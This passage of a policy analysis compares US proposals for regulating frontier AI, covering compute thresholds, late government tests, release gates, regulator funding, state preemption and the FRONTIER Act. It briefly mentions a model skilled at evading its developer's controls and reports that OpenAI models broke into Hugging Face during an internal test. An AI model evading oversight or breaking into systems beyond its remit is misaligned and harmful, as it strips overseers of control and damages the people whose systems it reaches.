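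| Who tests | CAISI, plus certified private assessors | The developer and an independent evaluator | The developer, with yearly outside audits | Government examiners, later joined by private verifiers |
| Who decides on release | The developer | The developer, unless the agency or a court steps in | The developer, after attesting | The developer, within federal standards |
| Who can stop a model | Nobody new | An agency, directly or through a court | Not specified | Senior officials for 72 hours, then a court |
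| State laws | Overridden on frontier safety | Kept unless federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's plan | No explicit position | Kept where they are stricter |

### A model that only some plans would cover

Under Anthropic's plan, a company that spends $2 billion a year on AI research and trains its largest model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would have to publish risk reports and engage an evaluator. Its research spending is twice the plan's threshold, and its model used five times the threshold for computing.

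ARI's rules would not apply to the company. It probably meets the spending test, but its model used only half the 10²⁶ operations required by the computing test. Google's proposal would start with the same threshold. OpenAI gives no figure, but the state laws it wants Congress to build on also use 10²⁶. The company would have duties in Europe, where the threshold is 10²⁵, but most of the American plans would impose none.

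Whether this matters depends on what 5 × 10²⁵ operations can produce. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 5 × 10²⁵ next year and 10²⁵ in about three years and four months. Anthropic's lower figure would cover the ability for that long, but it would also regulate some companies whose models are harmless. Anthropic, Google and ARI all accept that a test of abilities should eventually replace or supplement the computing figure.

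The choice of dangers also affects which models qualify. Google's proposed test of abilities covers hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model that was poor at both but good at evading its developer's controls might never qualify. ARI includes loss of control and also large-scale manipulation, which Anthropic leaves out. In *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (*Tech Policy Press*), Gondwe (2026) criticises Google for helping to decide which harms get regulated. The same criticism applies to every company that writes such a list, even a longer one.

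### When the government's test runs late

Suppose a company big enough to fall under all four plans trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A government team has 30 days to test it but needs 45. By day 30, the team has seen the model break into one well-defended system and is still checking whether the safeguards would stop a customer from using the model to do the same.

Under OpenAI's plan, the company could release the model to customers on day 30, 15 days before the team finished. OpenAI's exception covers delays caused by staff, hardware "or other constraints", and doesn't exclude delays that the developer caused, for instance by handing over the model late. Congress could fix this by pausing the countdown whenever the testers are waiting for something from the developer.

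Anthropic's plan doesn't require a government test before each release, but it allows a government agency to take over the evaluator's role. If the agency did so here, it could argue that the evaluation was incomplete and seek a fine or a ban on further releases. The company might still be able to launch on day 30, depending on which of Anthropic's options Congress had chosen. An agency that worked as Amodei describes would presumably make the company wait.

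Google would not make the release depend on the government's test. The company could launch after attesting that it had followed its own plan. Under the later, compulsory stage of Hassabis's proposal, the model would have to pass the test before release, so a delay in testing would delay the launch.

ARI's answer depends on the unfinished check of the safeguards. Developers would have to state in their plans when they would stop, and ARI gives the example of a dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate. The company would then have to hold the model back until the dispute was settled. If it launched anyway, officials could issue an emergency order, which would lapse on day 33 unless they had gone to court. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and a single break-in during a test might not be enough.

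A simple calculation shows why no fixed rule for late tests is satisfactory. Let *c* be what each day of waiting costs the company and its customers, *w* the number of extra days, *p* the chance that the rest of the test reveals a serious danger that the company can then remove, and *L* the harm avoided. Waiting is worthwhile when

*pL* > *wc*.

Suppose waiting costs $20 million a day, so 15 days cost $300 million, and the possible harm is $10 billion. If the tests so far have found nothing and *p* is 1%, waiting saves $100 million on average, so the company should launch. If the team has just watched the model break into a hardened system and *p* is 10%, waiting saves $1 billion on average, so the company should wait. A law could allow for both cases by letting the company launch on day 30 unless the testers show a judge or senior official what they have found and why they need more time.

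### Whether CAISI could keep up

Late tests could become common. Khan (2026) critiques OpenAI's plan in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a paper for the Institute for Security + Technology, a think tank. Khan points out that the test would bind developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed. If CAISI could test two models at a time and each test took 30 days, it could finish about 24 tests a year. If five developers each released six models that needed testing that year, six of the 30 could go on sale without a finished evaluation. With its present budget of $10 million, CAISI might complete far fewer tests.

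OpenAI's plan also has problems that money would not solve. Khan notes that there are no agreed ways to measure loss of control or AI that improves AI, and that OpenAI would leave CAISI to develop them later with the companies it measures. The plan does not define "severe risk", although testing duties, whistleblower protections and liability all depend on the term. OpenAI presents its recommendations as guiding principles and expects others to refine the details. This is reasonable for a first proposal, but Congress would have to do most of the difficult drafting before anyone could enforce the plan.

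Khan also questions OpenAI's wish for a new market of private assessors, because with only about five frontier developers to examine, a government team might be quicker to set up and more independent. ARI would similarly start with government examiners, because it thinks no healthy market of verifiers exists yet.

### Should anyone be able to block a release?

OpenAI writes that democratic governments "must ultimately determine the rules" and that no single company should set the pace of AI. Yet under its plan, a chief executive could launch a model the day after receiving an unfavorable CAISI report, as long as the company published a reply. OpenAI could answer that Congress would have chosen this arrangement, and that published findings would let voters and legislators respond. But they would be responding after people were already using the model, and a better law the following year would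 not undo the harm from a weapon or a self-spreading attack.

Meta makes the fullest case against requiring models to pass a review before release. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects such reviews and warns that the United States could lose its lead if a model is delayed "even by a month". Meta would instead give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. Meta sells AI products, so a delay would lose it money, but its argument still deserves an answer on the merits.

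A review that added a month to every launch would shorten the American lead by about a month in total, not a month per model, because developers would keep training the next model during each review. If American companies were six months ahead of foreign rivals, they would release each new model with a five-month lead. The delay would be a real disadvantage, particularly for people who defend computer systems, but a much smaller one than Zuckerberg's warning suggests. It could grow if reviewers were slow or companies had to stop research while they waited.

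The better argument against a release gate is that a model can be dangerous before release. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and a thief can steal the weights of an unreleased model. Under Meta's plan, officials would see a model earlier than they would in a test just before launch. But an unfinished model may lack abilities that the final one has, and the plan provides no way to act on what officials see. ARI addresses the risk before release by applying its standards and emergency powers to models that developers use internally.

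Another objection is that officials might lack the skill to use the power well. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, two former government AI advisers and a colleague, say in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is no settled science of frontier assessment. They want any new body to admit that its early results deserve only provisional confidence. A test that wrongly fails a safe model one time in ten would block three of the 30 models in the earlier example. Such errors are a good reason to allow quick appeals and second tests. The lack of settled science also weakens the case for relying on developers, since they use the same immature methods and have a stake in launching their models.

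Political misuse is a more immediate worry after the Commerce Department's letter of 12 June, which kept Fable 5 offline for 19 days. Under ARI's rules, the government would have had to ask a court for an extension within three days and then produce substantial evidence. The government's case looks weak on the public evidence, though a judge might have seen classified material.

Anthropic had published its own safeguards against such misuse two days before the letter arrived. One option would confine the agency to the four listed situations, so that it could not act on its own view of the risk. Another would require it to treat equally capable models alike, whoever made them. The first option has a drawback, because an intelligence agency might know about a danger that no evaluator had found. Neither ARI's rules nor Anthropic's would prevent another letter like Lutnick's unless Congress also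 limited the export powers he used.

Giving officials the power to block the most dangerous models therefore seems justified, provided that they must use published criteria and quickly persuade a court. Without those limits, the power could be worse than none, since officials could use it to punish a company they disliked or protect one they favoured.

### Who pays the regulator, and who benefits

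Supporters of a FINRA-style body say it could hire experts at market salaries and change its rules faster than a government department. Fortune (2026) observes that it also has a political advantage. The Trump administration has repeatedly said that it doesn't want to license AI, and a body at arm's length from government, with voluntary tests at first, avoids that label. Three days after Hassabis published his proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop, according to Nguyen and colleagues.

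Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. FINRA tries to limit industry influence by giving public members a majority on its board. But those members' interests can change over time, for example if they hope to work in the industry later. Google proposes a mixed board without promising a public majority.

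Nguyen and colleagues would let AI companies pay for shared testing tools but not for writing the standards. They would also tie each company's funding to guaranteed access over several years, so that the company could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result. ARI would send developers' fees through a fund run by the regulator, limit how much of a verifier's income could come from one developer, and rotate examiners. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in important cases.

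ARI's plan also provides a check on lenient verifiers. In its final phase, each developer would have two verifiers for every kind of risk, one that it chose and one that the government assigned. The regulator would investigate large disagreements between them. If the developer's choice missed half of all serious flaws, the government's missed one in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one serious flaw in 20 would get past both.

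Regulation can also help big companies by burdening smaller ones. If complying cost $10 million a year, that would be 0.5% of the $2 billion research budget in the earlier example. For a company that spent only ARI's minimum of $100 million on training, it would equal 10% of that spending. All four plans leave most start-ups out, which limits the problem. But the largest developers can influence the standards through their seats on a board or the staff they lend to a regulator. Pielemeier and colleagues report that some competitors have objected to the leading companies' proposals.

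### What would happen to state laws

The plans differ on when federal law could override state rules, including deadlines for reporting a serious incident. From January 2027, New York and Illinois will normally allow 72 hours, while Anthropic proposes 15 days nationally. ARI would let a federal rule replace a state rule only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well, so the 72-hour deadlines would remain in force. Anthropic would let Congress override closely related state reporting rules once federal law matched Anthropic's framework. The 15-day deadline could then replace the 72-hour ones, although Anthropic presents its approach as protective of state law. OpenAI would override state laws on the same frontier risks and doesn't propose a deadline.

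Anthropic's plan would improve on California's law in one respect, by requiring developers to report stolen weights even if nobody had been hurt. It would still require them to report loss of control only after death or injury, so, like California's law, it probably would not have required a report on the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's plan covers incidents with "deployed models", which might also exclude a break-in during an internal test. Both companies wrote their plans before the Hugging Face break-in.

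Supporters of a single national law say that different state rules are expensive and confusing. Londono (2026) makes this argument in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, of Senator Maria Cantwell's frontier AI framework. The argument is stronger when state rules conflict than when they differ only in strictness, since a company that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets a 15-day deadline.

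Khan's most important warning is that Congress could override state laws before their federal replacements are ready. Congress can override those laws in a sentence, but CAISI would need years to build reliable tests and certify assessors, and developers could face neither set of rules in the meantime. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty until officials certified that its federal replacement was working.

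### Bills in Congress

On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act for comment, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports.

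House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), even though a Democrat had helped write it. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Obernolte and Trahan then turned the part about frontier models into a separate bill, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced on 23 July with two more members from each party. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to publish a safety plan, follow it and pay for an annual audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at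 least $10 billion in spending over the same period would also need a licensed private verifier to judge whether their precautions were adequate.

That goes further than the state laws, none of which requires a safety plan to be adequate. But under the bill, precautions count as adequate when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could argue that a model worth hundreds of billions of dollars to the economy justifies a considerable chance of disaster, and verifiers would have no agreed way to check that calculation.

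The bill gives verifiers a strong reason to be strict, because one that approved a dangerous model could lose its licence unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer then failed to make. To protect its licence, a verifier might list every fault it could imagine, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

Unlike California's law, the bill would count any loss of control as a reportable incident, even if no one was hurt. One weakness is that a Commerce Department official could raise the bill's computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

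The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50. It would override state laws that add duties on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but states could still protect consumers and children. In effect, the bill combines Anthropic's idea of a government power to intervene with much of OpenAI's position on state law.

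Congress had passed none of this by early December. In September the FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January will lapse and will have to be reintroduced.

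Democrats will then control both chambers. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think the change could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but won't end the patchwork of state laws. The FRONTIER Act had three Democratic sponsors, so a new version might start with some support. The new majority may demand a weaker override of state laws, given how House Democrats received the June draft. President Trump could veto the result, and his administration opposes licensing, so compulsory testing seems more plausible than compulsory approval.

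California may act sooner. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom proposed giving the state an emergency power to shut down AI systems, along with minimum safety standards, compulsory outside oversight and a limit on AI that improves itself, according to *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Newsom leaves office in January, so the legislature and his successor will decide whether to adopt these proposals. If they do, a federal override would take away the state's power to shut down a dangerous model, which will be much harder to negotiate than overriding a reporting deadline.
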